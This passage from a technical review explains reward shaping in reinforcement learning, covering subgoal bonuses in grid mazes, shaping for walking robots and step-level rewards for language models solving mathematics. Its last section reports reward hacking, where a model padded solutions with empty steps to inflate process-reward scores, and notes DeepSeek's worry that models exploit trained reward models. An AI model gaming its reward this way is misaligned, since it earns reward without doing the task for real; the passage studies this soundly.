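Zhai and colleagues prove that the pattern from the ten-square corridor holds generally in the single-path setting when moves have predictable results. Bonuses cut the number of sweeps from the whole distance to the longest stretch between rewards, and the agent still takes the shortest route. The bonus can be any size as long as it is positive and the same for every subgoal, because every route collects the same bonuses and the shortest one collects them soonest.

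When a designer's knowledge is incomplete, the number of sweeps depends on the longest stretch left between known subgoals. If the designer of this grid knew only one of the two subgoals, the longest stretch would be five steps whichever one it was, and the agent would need five sweeps. Adding subgoals to a stretch that is already short would not reduce the number of sweeps.

### When routes pass different subgoals

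In the multi-path setting, the size of the bonus matters, as it did in the corridor with the side passage. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the goal is worth 10. One route takes four steps. Another takes six and passes a subgoal with a bonus b on its second step. The returns are

four-step route: 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29

six-step route: 0.9b + 0.9⁵ × 10 = 0.9b + 5.90

The six-step route wins when b exceeds about 1.54. The limit depends on the rest of the task:

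| Setting | The six-step route wins when the bonus exceeds |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, one subgoal on step 2 | 1.54 |
| The same, and every step costs 1 | 2.92 |
| The same as the first row, but with a second subgoal on step 4 | 0.85 each |
| The same as the first row, but γ = 0.99 | 0.20 |

Without discounting or a per-step penalty, both routes have the same task return, so any bonus, however small, makes the agent take the longer one.

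Zhai and colleagues give a general condition for the agent to go straight to the goal. Let B be the reward for the goal, d the number of steps to it, and e the number of steps to the nearest subgoal. Let h be the smallest number of steps between two subgoals or from a subgoal to the goal. If B/b is at least 1/(1 − γʰ), the agent takes the shortest way when

γᵈ⁻¹B > γᵉ⁻¹(b + γʰB)

and d is less than e + h − 1. The left side is the value of going straight to the goal. The right side is the most that the agent could get by visiting the subgoal first and reaching the goal h steps later. For the two routes above, d = 4, e = 2 and h = 4, and the condition gives exactly the limit of 1.54. If the goal is worth less relative to the bonus, the agent might do better by collecting one bonus after another, and the right side becomes γᵉ⁻¹b/(1 − γʰ), as if it could collect a bonus every h steps forever.

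A second theorem covers states from which the agent can't reach the goal without passing a subgoal. It gives conditions under which the agent heads for the nearest subgoal after only as many sweeps as there are steps to it, which is what makes learning fast:

γ + γʰ ≤ 1 and B/b < 1/(1 − γʰ)

These conditions are very strict. They ensure that a subgoal one step nearer is worth more than everything the agent could collect after going to a farther one. With γ = 0.9, the subgoals must be at least 22 steps apart, and at that distance the goal must be worth less than 1.11 times the bonus.

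The theorem also states that when γ + γʰ > 1, B/b must lie between 1/(1 − γʰ) and (1 − γ)/γ¹⁺ʰ, but the lower limit is then above the upper one, so no bonus satisfies it. The argument works when γ + γʰ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and subgoals 44 steps apart, for example, the goal could be worth about 11 times the bonus. Zhai and colleagues say that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in their experiments bonuses helped with subgoals much closer together than this.

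The trade-off between fast learning and the shortest route appears when the six-step route has subgoals on both step 2 and step 4. The table gives each route's value, calculated at the start square in each sweep.

| Sweep | Four-step route | Six-step route, bonuses of 0.5 | Six-step route, bonuses of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 0.81 | 3.26 |
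| 5 | 7.29 | 0.81 | 3.26 |
| 6 | 7.29 | 6.72 | 9.16 |

With bonuses of either 0.5 or 2, the agent can reach the goal by the longer route after two sweeps instead of four. With bonuses of 0.5, it switches to the shorter route at the fourth sweep and stays there. With bonuses of 2, it also switches at the fourth sweep, but it returns to the longer route at the sixth, when the value of the goal propagates back along that route. The later sweeps therefore make its behavior worse as measured by the task reward.

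### Keys, doors and a detour of twelve steps

Zhai and colleagues tested these predictions in MiniGrid, a set of small simulated mazes. In the first maze, a single path led to a goal worth 10, and some squares along it had markers worth 1. In the second, three paths led to the goal behind locked doors, and the agent earned 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened. The agent saw the whole maze, including which markers, keys and doors were left. The researchers trained 100 Q-learning agents for each setting and counted how many reached the goal in a test.

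| Maze | Training episodes | Agents that reached the goal, task reward only | Agents that reached the goal, with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 18 | 6 | 59 |
| Single path | 36 | 10 | 100 |
| Three doors | 40 | 3 | 90 |
| Three doors | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Three doors | 160 | 74 | 100 |

They repeated both comparisons with three neural-network methods: DQN, which is a form of Q-learning, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. The bonuses sped up learning with all three. For methods that learn from complete returns, one-time bonuses have an advantage over a potential because they don't cancel out. A failed episode in which the agent found a key therefore has a higher return than one in which it found nothing.

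The 4-Door maze tested the trade-off. Its shortest route takes 12 steps and has the fewest doors, and its longest has at least three doors. Keys and doors were again worth 2 each, and the goal was worth 10 for some agents and 1,000 for others. The table shows the average number of steps that 100 Q-learning agents took in test episodes of at most 324 steps.

| Training episodes | Steps, goal worth 10 | Steps, goal worth 1,000 |
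|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.5 (64 agents reached the goal) | 84.4 (71 reached it) |
| 150 | 24.7 (99 reached it) | 22.5 (100 reached it) |
| 350 | 22.7 | 20.9 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

When the goal was worth 10, all 100 agents ended up on a 24-step route with six bonuses. The twelve extra steps reduce the goal's discounted value from 3.14 to 0.89. This loss of 2.25 is only a little more than one undiscounted bonus. The agents also became slightly slower after episode 350, as in the example with bonuses of 2.

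When the goal was worth 1,000, the same detour would have reduced the value of reaching it by 225, far more than all the bonuses together. These agents also started on long routes, but most later found the shortest one. The final averages and their spread are consistent with 77 agents taking the 12-step route and 23 taking a 13-step route with one more bonus. One extra step reduces that value by about 31 here, so those 23 had probably not finished learning. The agents that used neural networks also chose a longer route when the goal was worth 10 and the shortest when it was worth 1,000.

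### How small a bonus can be

For a Q-learner whose estimates start at 0, raising the goal reward from 10 to 1,000 has the same effect as lowering the bonuses from 2 to 0.02. The agents with these relatively tiny bonuses reached the goal at least as often after 50 and 150 episodes. This is consistent with Müller and Kudenko's condition, which any positive bonus meets when estimates start at 0 and steps carry no penalty.

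A designer who doesn't know the routes can use this to choose a safe size. If the shortest route takes L steps, any longer one loses at least (1 − γ)γᴸ⁻¹B of the goal's value. A bonus b therefore can't make a longer route better if the agent can collect at most N bonuses and

N × b < (1 − γ)γᴸ⁻¹B

With γ = 0.9, a goal worth 10, a shortest route of L = 12 steps and at most N = 10 bonuses, the bonus b must be below about 0.031. The designer needs only upper limits for L and N, because overestimating them makes the bonus smaller than necessary but still safe.

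A bonus this small doesn't always speed up learning. If every step carries a penalty, the bonus may be too small to change the agent's behavior, and a neural network may fail to learn from it. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried one-time bonuses in MiniGrid with a pretrained decision model choosing the next subgoal. They rewarded each subgoal once, limited the total to 0.1 per episode, and found no gain. The small total may be the reason, but their agent also saw only the squares near it, so it had a harder task than the agents that saw the whole maze.

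Another remedy makes the length of the route part of the reward. *STO-RL* (2026) uses a language model to put subgoals in order, for agents that learn from recorded episodes. Its shaping reward depends on the time step t and the number k of the latest subgoal, through the potential

Φ = −t/(T × k)

where T is the maximum length of an episode. Two successful episodes of equal length then have the same shaped return whichever subgoals they include, and a longer one always has less. The proof requires γ to be above (T − 1)/T. For episodes of up to 100 steps, that means a discount factor above 0.99.

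### What a count of sweeps leaves out

A sweep requires a map of every state and every move. A real agent has to discover them by acting, and the effort this takes can grow much faster than the number of sweeps. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a chain of states with the start somewhere in the middle. With ten states on each side, the learning cost is at least 1,023 with the task reward alone and 220 with a bonus for exploring new states. Adding a shaping reward to that bonus brings it down to at most 22. With twenty states on each side, the lower bound for the task reward alone would exceed a million, while the upper bound with both additions would be 42.

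*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) gives a more modest estimate. It treats training as a random walk through the agent's possible parameter settings, where the time to cover a distance grows with the square of that distance. A single walk of nine units then takes time proportional to 81, while splitting it into three subtasks of three units each reduces this to 3 × 9 = 27. This assumes the agent keeps what it has learned from one subtask when it starts the next.

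The theorems on sweeps also assume that every action has a predictable result, all bonuses are equal and there are no penalties. They therefore don't cover Pac-Man, which has a penalty for being caught. Equal bonuses are also uncommon in practice. OpenAI's agent for Dota 2 earned 5 for winning, between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, and 6 for destroying a barracks, but only 0.006 for gaining gold. Zhai and colleagues point out that the large rewards are for one-way subgoals and the tiny ones are for events that can happen repeatedly.

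*Unpacking Reward Shaping*, a follow-up by Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), addresses random results and the number of samples the agent needs. The designer supplies a rough value for every state, and the method assumes that the true value is at most β times the rough one. The agent adds an exploration bonus that is larger in states with a high rough value and shrinks with each visit. It also caps its estimates at β times the rough value. Suppose a side corridor has a rough value of 2 and β is 1.5. The cap is then 3, so if the agent can earn 4 elsewhere, it soon stops entering the corridor and never has to explore what lies behind it.

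Gupta and colleagues prove that the reward lost during learning then depends mainly on how many states the rough values can't rule out, rather than on the total number of states. Because the exploration bonus fades, the agent still ends up with the best policy. The guarantee fails if β times the rough value of a state on the best route is still below its true value, because the agent may then rule out that route. A larger β makes this less likely but rules out fewer states. In their simulations, the agent could choose β during training by comparing the returns from several candidates, with little loss unless the rough values were very inaccurate.

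The simulations used mazes with predictable moves, so they don't test the part of the proof that covers random ones. Shaping helped most in a corridor with the start in the middle, where it let the agent ignore the half leading away from the goal. It helped less in a corridor with only one direction to explore. Inaccurate values did little harm in an open grid unless they were very inaccurate, but they slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where the agent had few other ways to reach the goal.

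## Legged robots: partial knowledge and badly placed subgoals

Gupta and colleagues' method needs a rough value for every state, which the designer of a walking robot is unlikely to have. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Laud studied how much of that knowledge a designer can leave out, and tested the resulting methods in a grid and on a simulated two-legged robot.

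### How far ahead the agent must look

The *reward horizon* is the number of decisions an agent must make before it can tell from its rewards whether the first decision was good. In the ten-square corridor with only the task reward, the horizon is nine steps, because an agent starting in square 1 gets no reward in fewer steps. The one-time bonus on square 5 reduces the horizon to five steps, the distance from that square to the goal.

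More exactly, a task has a reward horizon of H if any action that is nearly the best over the next H steps is also nearly the best over the whole task. This only has to hold in the states that some near-optimal policy visits, which Laud calls a critical region. Laud and DeJong had already proved, in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), that the training time of a simple learning method depends on the horizon and the size of this region but not on the total number of states. The method tries every H-step plan from a state, settles on an action there and stops exploring that state.

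The horizon matters most, because the number of plans can grow exponentially with H. Even the number of reachable squares grows quickly. In an open grid, it is 2H² + 2H + 1, or 41 for a horizon of 4 and 221 for a horizon of 10.

A designer could get a short horizon just by attaching a huge reward to an action picked at random, which the agent would quickly learn to take. Laud therefore also requires that the action that looks best over H steps with shaping be nearly the best in the original task.

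One shaping reward meets this requirement with a horizon of just one step. It is the *opportunity value*:

γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the value of a state under the best policy for the original task. The opportunity value measures how much the agent's prospects improve when it moves from s to s′. It is the same as potential-based shaping with the ideal potential that Ng and colleagues suggested. Since designers seldom know V, Laud looked for approximations that require less knowledge.

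### Two ways to use partial knowledge

In *subgoal shaping*, the designer gives a high potential to a few important states and a low one to all others. The more demanding version uses the correct value V for each subgoal and the lowest value in the task, V_min, everywhere else. This misleads the agent whenever a good path happens to be between subgoals. Laud measures the resulting error by following the best policy for n steps and averaging

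γⁿ × (V(sₙ) − V_min)

over all the paths, counting 0 for those that end on a subgoal. Suppose a fifth of the paths miss the subgoals after five steps, and the states they reach are worth 50 more than V_min. With γ = 0.99, the error is 0.2 × 0.95 × 50 = 9.5. If the designer can tolerate an error of that size, the shaping reduces the horizon to five steps.

Accepting a larger error allows a shorter horizon but may lead to worse decisions. These come from an agent that commits itself after looking only H steps ahead, so they don't contradict the theorem that a potential leaves the best policy unchanged. A Q-learner keeps correcting its estimates, so the error mainly lengthens its training.

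The less demanding version of subgoal shaping needs no correct values. The designer simply gives subgoals a higher number than other states.

*Dynamic shaping* is for designers who can recognize good behavior but cannot turn that judgement into numbers. During training, the program learns the shaping reward from the designer's judgements of the agent's behavior. This only makes sense if the shaping reward is much easier to learn than the task.

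### What the grid experiments found

Laud tested these ideas on an empty grid of 100 by 100 squares. The agent starts in the lower left corner and must reach the upper right one, at least 198 steps away. It receives a reward of -1 for each step. A fifth of the time, its move goes in a random direction. The agent learns by ordinary Q-learning.

With the opportunity value as the shaping reward, agents came within a few hundred steps of the best route after two million training steps. Without shaping, they needed about 19 million training steps before they could reach the goal in under 5,000 steps. Laud also used potentials designed to produce particular horizons. Training took about 800,000 steps with a horizon of 12 and 3.5 million with a horizon of 34, so nearly tripling the horizon more than quadrupled the training time.

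Subgoals also helped, but less as the distance between them grew. Laud tried spacings of 1, 4, 7 and 10 steps, and all of them worked better than no shaping. The potential dropped back to its low level as soon as the agent left a subgoal, the same fault that hurt the naive potential in Okudo and Yamada's four rooms. Random moves made this worse, because even an agent following the best policy will often miss a distant subgoal. A move goes the intended way 85% of the time, counting random moves that happen to go that way, so four moves in a row all go as intended 52% of the time, but ten in a row only 20%.

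For dynamic shaping, the only advice was that moving up or right is good. After each such move, the program updated the potential of the new square:

Φ(s′) ← Φ(s′) + 0.5 × [Φ(s) + 35 − Φ(s′)]

This moves it halfway towards a value 35 higher than that of the previous square. Agents given this advice needed about 800,000 steps, while those told about only one of the two directions needed about 3.5 million, so half of the advice still helped. The advice was also unusually reliable, because in an empty grid every move up or right brings the agent closer to the goal. A wall across the grid would make some of the advice wrong.

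### A walking robot and the wrong size of step

The simulated robot has two rounded feet on stiff legs, joined at the top by a bar. It walks by rocking from side to side and swinging whichever leg is off the ground. Each time its weight shifts to the other foot, the agent chooses one of four torques for rocking and one of four for swinging. An episode lasts about a minute and contains about thirty of these decisions.

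The task reward is the length of each step, so it isn't sparse, but it is short-sighted. It measures the immediate gain from a step but not the opportunity value, so a very long step earns a large reward even if it puts the robot in a position from which it stumbles.

Laud knew that walking requires rocking and swinging of a suitable size, but not what that size was. The shaping reward penalizes any difference from a target:

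F = −|rocking − target rocking| − |swinging − target swinging|

This is not a potential-based reward, so it can change which policy is best. Laud tried four pairs of targets. One came from measurements of the best walker trained without shaping, and the other three were guesses.

In the dynamic version, the program adjusted the targets before using them. For the first 500 episodes the robot moved at random, and the program scored each step by the robot's average speed minus the speed of the swinging leg when it hit the ground. The subtraction penalizes scuffing the feet. The program then settled on the targets that best matched these scores and began adding the shaping reward. The table shows roughly how far the robots walked per episode after 10,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. Without shaping, they reached about 12 m.

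| Initial targets | Rocking and swinging (radians) | Distance with fixed targets | Distance with adjusted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 and 0.2 | 3 m | 11.5 m |
| Medium | 0.1 and 0.5 | 7 m | 11.5 m |
| Measured | 0.15 and 1.02 | 12 m | 12 m |
| Large | 0.3 and 1.2 | 12.5 m | 13 m |

The small targets were worse than no advice, since the unshaped robots quickly learned to stumble forward about 6 m. A rough calculation shows why. A robot that covers 12 m in thirty steps averages 0.4 m per step, and one that covers 3 m averages 0.1 m. If the task reward is in metres, the better walker earns 0.3 more per step, but with the measured rocking and swinging, it loses 0.1 + 0.82 = 0.92 per step for missing the small targets. The shaped reward therefore favored the shuffling walk, so more training would not have helped.

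Targets that were too large didn't cause this harm and even worked slightly better than the measured ones. The measurements came from a walker that could still improve, so they weren't the best targets. But Laud tried only one pair of large targets, and much larger ones might have made the robot fall.

Adjusting the targets removed most of the damage from a bad guess, and all four dynamic versions passed 11 m before the unshaped robots did, but it required 500 episodes of random movement. A designer who is confident of the targets would do better to keep them fixed from the start.

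Laud also tried a harder version with finer measurements of the robot's position and random variation in the torques. It had 944,784 combinations of state and action, compared with 32,000 in the first version. After 10,000 episodes, robots with dynamic shaping walked over 10 m, while those without it walked less than 8 m. This gap may be only a difference in learning speed. The experiment started from the large targets, which had worked best before, so it doesn't show whether dynamic shaping could recover from a bad guess in the harder version.

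### A robot leg that learned to step up

On a real robot, subgoals can also be hard to reach precisely. In *Accelerating reinforcement learning on a robot by using subgoals*, Van Vliet, Caarls and colleagues trained one leg of Leo, a small humanoid robot, to step onto a platform. They fixed the robot's torso to a stand. Twenty times a second, the agent chose one of five voltages for the hip motor and one of five for the knee. It earned 100 when both the toe and heel touched the platform and lost 3.75 at every time step.

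Each subgoal was a 10 by 10 mm square that the toe had to reach. Van Vliet and colleagues used a method called MAXQ to divide the learning between several policies, instead of adding bonuses to the task reward. Each subgoal had its own policy, which learned to move the leg there. Another policy, called the root task, learned which subgoal to pursue next.

A subgoal policy received a *pseudo-reward* of 100 for reaching its subgoal and −100 for leaving the region in which that subgoal applied. It also lost the usual 3.75 per step. There was no discounting, so reaching the subgoal in n steps earned 100 − 3.75n, while leaving the region after m steps earned −100 − 3.75m. Leaving was better only if it saved more than 200 / 3.75 ≈ 53 steps. Without the penalty for leaving, the threshold would have been about 27 steps. The penalty therefore keeps the agent trying for longer, which matters early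 in training, when even a short movement takes many steps.

The root task never received the pseudo-rewards, so they could not inflate the value it learned for a detour, as one-time bonuses had done in the locked-door mazes. The leg could still take a detour if a subgoal's square was off the best path, because once the root task chose that subgoal, the subgoal's policy stayed in control until the toe reached the square or left the region.

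### Abandoning a subgoal early

The remedy is to interrupt the current policy and let the root task choose again, which Van Vliet and colleagues call hierarchical greedy execution. If the toe is already well placed to move toward the next subgoal, the root task can skip the rest of the detour.

Interrupting from the start would slow learning, because a policy that never reaches its subgoal cannot learn how to get there. The root task also learns the worth of a choice only when the chosen policy finishes. The chance of an interruption at each time step therefore rises with the training time t:

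p = κ / (T − t + κ) before time T, and p = 1 from then on

With the settings used, T = 300 seconds and κ = 5 seconds, the chance grows as follows.

| Training time | Chance of an interruption at each step |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1.6% |
| 150 seconds | 3.2% |
| 270 seconds | 14% |
| 295 seconds | 50% |
| 300 seconds or more | 100% |

For most of the first five minutes, a policy usually runs for dozens of steps without interruption. After that, the root task chooses a subgoal again at every step. It can switch only to a subgoal whose region contains the leg's current position, so it can't take shortcuts if the designer's regions don't overlap.

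Van Vliet and colleagues compared zero to three subgoals in simulation, with 100 runs for each setting. They measured learning time as the time the agent took to cut its number of steps to a tenth of the initial number, and final performance as the average number of steps to the goal after 50 minutes of training.

| Method | Learning time with subgoals | Final performance with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
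| One policy that keeps track of the current subgoal | slightly shorter | much worse |
| Separate policies with regions | halved with two subgoals | still much worse |
| Separate policies with regions and early abandonment | slightly shorter again | close to that without subgoals |

The regions produced most of the gain in speed. They reduce the number of states in which each policy has to learn and the number of choices open to the root task. Early abandonment recovered most of the lost performance, but agents without subgoals still took the fewest steps in the end. Van Vliet and colleagues suggest that letting the policy for the final goal also learn and act outside its region could close the remaining gap.

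A third subgoal saved little time, because an agent that had reached the second one soon found the platform anyway. This matches Zhai and colleagues' result that extra subgoals don't help on a stretch that is already short.

### Four places for one subgoal

To study bad placement, van Vliet and colleagues moved a single subgoal to four positions.

| Position | Learning time | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
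| a: near the best path | standard for comparison | standard for comparison |
| b: far from the best path and near the platform | longer | worse |
| c: a little farther from the platform than a | shorter | about the same |
| d: far from the best path and farther from the platform than b | not clearly different | worse |

The two positions farthest from the best path gave the worst final performance, but distance from the path did not predict learning time. Position d was about as far from the path as b, but only b slowed learning. Van Vliet and colleagues suggest that the foot hits the platform less often when the subgoal is farther from the platform. A designer who judges placements by early progress could therefore choose d without noticing that it leads to a worse final movement.

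Early abandonment improved final performance by roughly the same amount at all four positions, so bad positions still led to worse results than good ones. It reduced learning time most at position b.

### What changed on the real leg

On the real robot, the researchers then compared training without subgoals to training with two subgoals and early abandonment. They discarded runs with hardware faults and averaged the results over 12 usable runs. In some of the discarded runs, the toe sensor had stuck on and the robot earned the reward by kicking its own rear, probably because any contact at the heel then counted as reaching the platform.

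Without subgoals, the real leg learned about as quickly as the simulated one. Two subgoals still helped the real leg, but it learned more slowly than in simulation. The leg shook as the toe neared a subgoal, probably because sensor noise and play in the gears made it hard to hit a 10 mm square. A well-placed subgoal can thus still be too small for the robot's precision. A larger square would be easier to hit, though van Vliet and colleagues did not test one.

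The simulated runs lasted 50 minutes, but a software fault ended the real runs after 13, so they can't show whether early abandonment also recovers the final performance on a real robot.

### Choosing positions by practice

If a robot can practice on similar tasks beforehand, a program can choose the subgoal positions so that the designer doesn't have to. *Dynamic Subgoal-based Exploration via Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Poloczek and Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a Mars rover whose engineers trained it in an indoor arena of rocks. The engineers didn't know the exact terrain on Mars, but the arena was similar to it. Such practice is expensive, so the program should use as few steps as possible.

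In their method, a design for two subgoals consists of four coordinates. In each practice trial, the program chooses a design, a number of training steps τ and a number of repeated runs q. It trains a new Q-learning agent in each run and scores the design by the task reward alone.

The program then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how well an untried design would do and how uncertain that prediction is. The model also covers training length, so a short trial provides some information about the result of a long one. The next trial is the one with the highest value of

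expected improvement in the best predicted performance / (τ × q)

This way of choosing time-consuming trials is called Bayesian optimization. The program divides each trial's predicted improvement by its total number of training steps, because otherwise it would always choose the longest training and the most repetitions. A trial of 1,000 steps repeated 20 times therefore needs 20 times the predicted improvement of one of 200 steps repeated five times to rank equally.

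The agent pursues one subgoal at a time, guided by a potential that peaks at 0.2 on the subgoal and fades with distance. When the agent arrives, the program switches to the next subgoal's potential. This breaks Devlin and Kudenko's rule that an arrival and the departure after it must use the same version of the potential. If the next subgoal is five squares away, the agent gains about 0.2 on arrival but loses only about 0.06 on leaving. It keeps the other 0.14 as a one-time bonus, which could make a detour worthwhile. The search gives some protection, because a design that causes a long detour gets a poor score.

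### How well the chosen subgoals worked

Wang and colleagues tested the chosen designs in new environments of the same kind. The table gives the agent's average cost with subgoals divided by its cost without them, so a number below 1 means the subgoals helped. Training steps are in brackets.

| Task | Early in training | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid with one wall | 0.46 (100) | 0.07 (500) | 0.07 (1,000) |
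| Larger grid with two walls | 0.78 (1,000) | 0.11 (5,000) | 0.06 (10,000) |
| Car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill | 0.98 (1,000) | 0.99 (5,000) | 0.35 (10,000) |
| Key and door, two subgoals | 1.46 (500) | 1.36 (2,500) | 0.33 (5,000) |
| Key and door, three subgoals | 1.03 (500) | 0.53 (2,500) | 0.36 (5,000) |

In a sixth task, where the agent collects a treasure on its way to the goal, the subgoals cut the reward by more than half after 200 steps but multiplied it by 18 after 2,000. Even well-chosen subgoals can therefore hurt an agent that has very little time to learn.

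The results for the key tasks are weaker than the threefold improvement suggests, because that improvement appeared only after 5,000 steps of training, while the search covered at most 1,000. At 1,000 steps, the ratios were only 0.74 with two subgoals and 0.94 with three. The ratios with two subgoals also varied widely, from 0.70 at 2,000 steps to 1.36 at 2,500, so single entries are not very reliable.

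The chosen positions often made sense. In the larger grid, the search at first tended to put a subgoal near the goal, but later moved it to the first doorway. In the key tasks, the key could be near either side wall. One design sent the agent to the far side first, since its random moves would probably find a key on the near side. Searching for positions partly solves the problem of a state that helps only in some circumstances, because the program selects positions that work well on average. Designs with randomly placed subgoals generally did poorly.

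However, the practice requires a lot of experience. The program begins with ten trials at each training length, and each trial has at least five repetitions. For the small grid, the lengths are 200, 600 and 1,000 steps, so the initial trials alone take at least 90,000 steps, as many as 90 full training runs in a new environment. The method is worthwhile only if practice is much easier to run than the real task or the robot will face many similar tasks.

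Adding subgoals increases the number of trials needed. When Wang and colleagues informally let the program choose how many subgoals to use, it almost immediately went to the maximum, because its calculation included no penalty for extra subgoals. For a design with d coordinates, they recommend at least 2d − 1 initial trials, which is seven for two subgoals and eleven for three. If these trials would use more than a third of the practice budget, they recommend a design with fewer coordinates.

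## Rewarding correct steps in mathematical reasoning

A program can search for good positions for a robot's subgoals because each position is a pair of coordinates. A language model that solves mathematics problems also receives a sparse reward, usually for the right final answer, but its intermediate states are partial solutions. Designers cannot list the good partial solutions in advance, so they need a way to judge steps they have never seen.

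### A written solution as an episode

A language model writes one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added, so every action has a predictable result. The episode ends when the model writes a marker that ends its answer or reaches a length limit. The discount factor is nearly always 1, so a correct answer is worth the same however long the solution is.

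Designers who reward steps usually treat each step, a whole line of reasoning, as one action. For example, the cost of four notebooks at £3 each and five pens at £2 each can be found in three steps: 4 × 3 = 12, 5 × 2 = 10, and 12 + 10 = 22. This solution passes through four states, from the problem alone to the problem followed by all three steps.

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* scores each step. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly simplified, they are

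outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the score of the first step and T is the number of steps. If the model ends with 12 + 10 = 21, the outcome reward is 0, the same as for a solution that is wrong from the start. Step scores of 1, 1 and 0 would show where the mistake is.

Outcome rewards teach little when problems are hard. In a popular training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each one gets an *advantage*:

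advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every solution in the group fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 solutions per problem, this happens 19% of the time for a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten, and 85% of the time for one that succeeds on one attempt in a hundred.

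Step scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a second language model trained to rate steps. People labeled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used training set. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, produced their labels automatically. They had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and labeled the latest step in the partial solution correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

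Such scorers are good at choosing between finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Its choices were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single solution. Results like these gave reason to expect that step scores would also help in training.

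### Solutions padded with trivial steps

Gao and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward was 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of the step scores, each between 0 and 1. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the MATH problems. Training on the answer reward alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, the model solved only 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, and accuracy fell further with later passes.

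The model had learned to pad its solutions. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which contained no mathematics but scored above 0.9. Later steps were only a single word or symbol, yet still received between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer. This is *reward hacking*, earning high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's intended purpose.

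The text only grows, so the model can never return to an earlier state, and every state is one-way in Zhai and colleagues' sense. One-way states rule out reward loops when bonuses are given only for a fixed list of subgoals. They don't help here, because the scorer will reward any number of new steps.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek chose not to use step scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained only with rule-based rewards. A program compared each final answer with the known one or ran the model's code against tests, and the model earned another reward for using the right format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning, whether they scored steps or answers, because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs and because retraining them was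 expensive. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists two further reasons from DeepSeek's account of its early failed attempts. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct.

R1-Zero's success shows that an outcome reward can be enough to train a model that already solves about one problem in six. It is weaker evidence about problems so hard that every solution in a group fails.

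### Sums, caps, differences and minimums

The incentive to pad depends on how the designer combines the step scores. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 to the steps of a correct three-step solution, and 0.95 to any trivial step. A padded solution adds seven trivial steps after the first step, for ten in total. An idle solution has ten trivial steps and never reaches an answer.

| Rule | Three steps, correct | Ten steps, padded but correct | Ten steps, idle |
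|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 2.60 | 9.25 | 9.50 |
| Cap: score − 0.85, but never above 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Difference: each score minus the next one | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Lowest score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, padding more than triples it. Even if a correct answer adds 5, the idle solution gets 9.5 and the short correct one only 7.6. Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem, because padding raises the average from 0.87 to 0.93. Gao and colleagues likewise found that averaging the scores, or subtracting a fixed amount per step, could still favor padded solutions.

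The cap gives good steps zero reward and poor steps a negative reward, so an extra step can never increase the total. If the seven trivial steps each scored 0.80 instead of 0.95, they would lower the total by 0.35.

The difference rule gives the last step a reward of 0 and the second-to-last step its own score. The scores in between cancel, as they do with a potential, so the total reward is the first step's score. But the sign is the opposite of that in potential-based shaping, so the rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score. A good step therefore still gets more credit than a bad one, even when the model learns from complete returns, where a potential has little effect. However, the proof of policy invariance doesn't apply.

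A trivial step with a score of 0.95 still gets more credit than a difficult one with 0.8. Applying the cap first nearly removes this gap, which may be why the combination did best. It solved 31.4% of the MATH problems, compared with 30.7% for differences alone, 30.3% for the cap alone and 30.6% for the answer reward alone. Across six models, the combination scored between 0.4 points lower and 0.9 points higher than the answer reward alone. The corrections prevented the collapse, but the step scores added little to the answer reward.

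Cheng and colleagues used the lowest score, on the grounds that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its return, and later steps get 0. In practice they used a soft version, which multiplies each score r by a weight that is larger for low scores:

weight = exp(−r / 0.1) / (sum of exp(−r / 0.1) over all steps)

With the scores in the table, this gives 0.84 for the short solution and 0.89 for the padded one, so a slight incentive to pad remains.

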